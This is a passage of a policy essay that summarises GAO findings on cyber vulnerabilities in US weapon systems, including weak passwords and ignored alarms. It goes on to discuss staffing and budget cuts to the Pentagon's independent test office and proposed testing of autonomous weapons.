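GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the broadest public evidence on whether American weapons withstand such attacks. It draws on reports of tests conducted between 2012 and 2017 and on interviews with programme officials. In nearly all the weapons under development, Pentagon testers had routinely found vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission. The Pentagon then planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its portfolio of major weapons.

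The test teams used relatively simple tools. A two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems still had the default passwords that came with their commercial or open-source software. One team took over operators' terminals and could see their screens as they worked. Another displayed a message telling operators to insert two quarters to continue.

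Some systems had protections that failed in use. One system limited what each user could do, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Another had an alarm that detected the attackers, but its warning light was always red, so the crew had learned to ignore it. Both systems would have passed a checklist that recorded only whether they had an access control or an intrusion alarm.

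The officials GAO met generally thought their weapons were secure. Boeing's engineers were just as confident about their helicopter before the HACMS tests. Some officials dismissed test results as unrealistic. Their complaint had some basis, because testers may start with access that an armed group would have to obtain first. But an enemy can spend years on one weapon, whereas a test team typically has days or weeks.

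Repairs were slow even when officials accepted the findings. One programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Officials said they had identified solutions but had not implemented them, and blamed a contractor error.

GAO did not publicly identify the weapons, so readers can't tell how many were lethal robots or how many an outsider could have reached by radio. One system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people nearby. The results therefore don't show that an armed group could have seized these weapons, but programme officials' confidence in their security is still poor evidence that a group couldn't seize them.

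GAO's 2021 follow-up found that programmes had better access to experts, more cyber tests and more guidance. But three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors have little reason to build protection that a contract doesn't require. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps explain to programmes how to write such requirements, as the Air Force had already done.

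### The test office and its budget

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the most realistic tests of major weapons and reports on them to both Congress and the defence secretary. The director's independence matters because the services that run most tests also want the weapons. In its report for fiscal 2018, the office said its attack teams were finding it harder to break into networks and stay there, but judged that defences were not improving faster than the abilities of likely enemies.

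In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and argued that some of its work was redundant. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate committee would make the same office responsible for confirming that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", and Schiff's bill would add the incident repository.

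The services have their own testers, so some testing is probably duplicated, but repeated independent tests can find flaws the first one missed. Suppose, for illustration, that each test has a 30 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in the command link. Three independent tests would have a 66 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), compared with 30 percent if the budget pays for only one. The benefit is smaller if every team uses the same methods.

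Schiff's quarterly tests would strain the office further. An army with 50 types of covered weapons would need 200 cyber tests a year, and few specialists can attack a weapon convincingly. Automated tools could repeat the routine checks after each update, leaving the specialists to attack new designs and the parts that can fire a gun.
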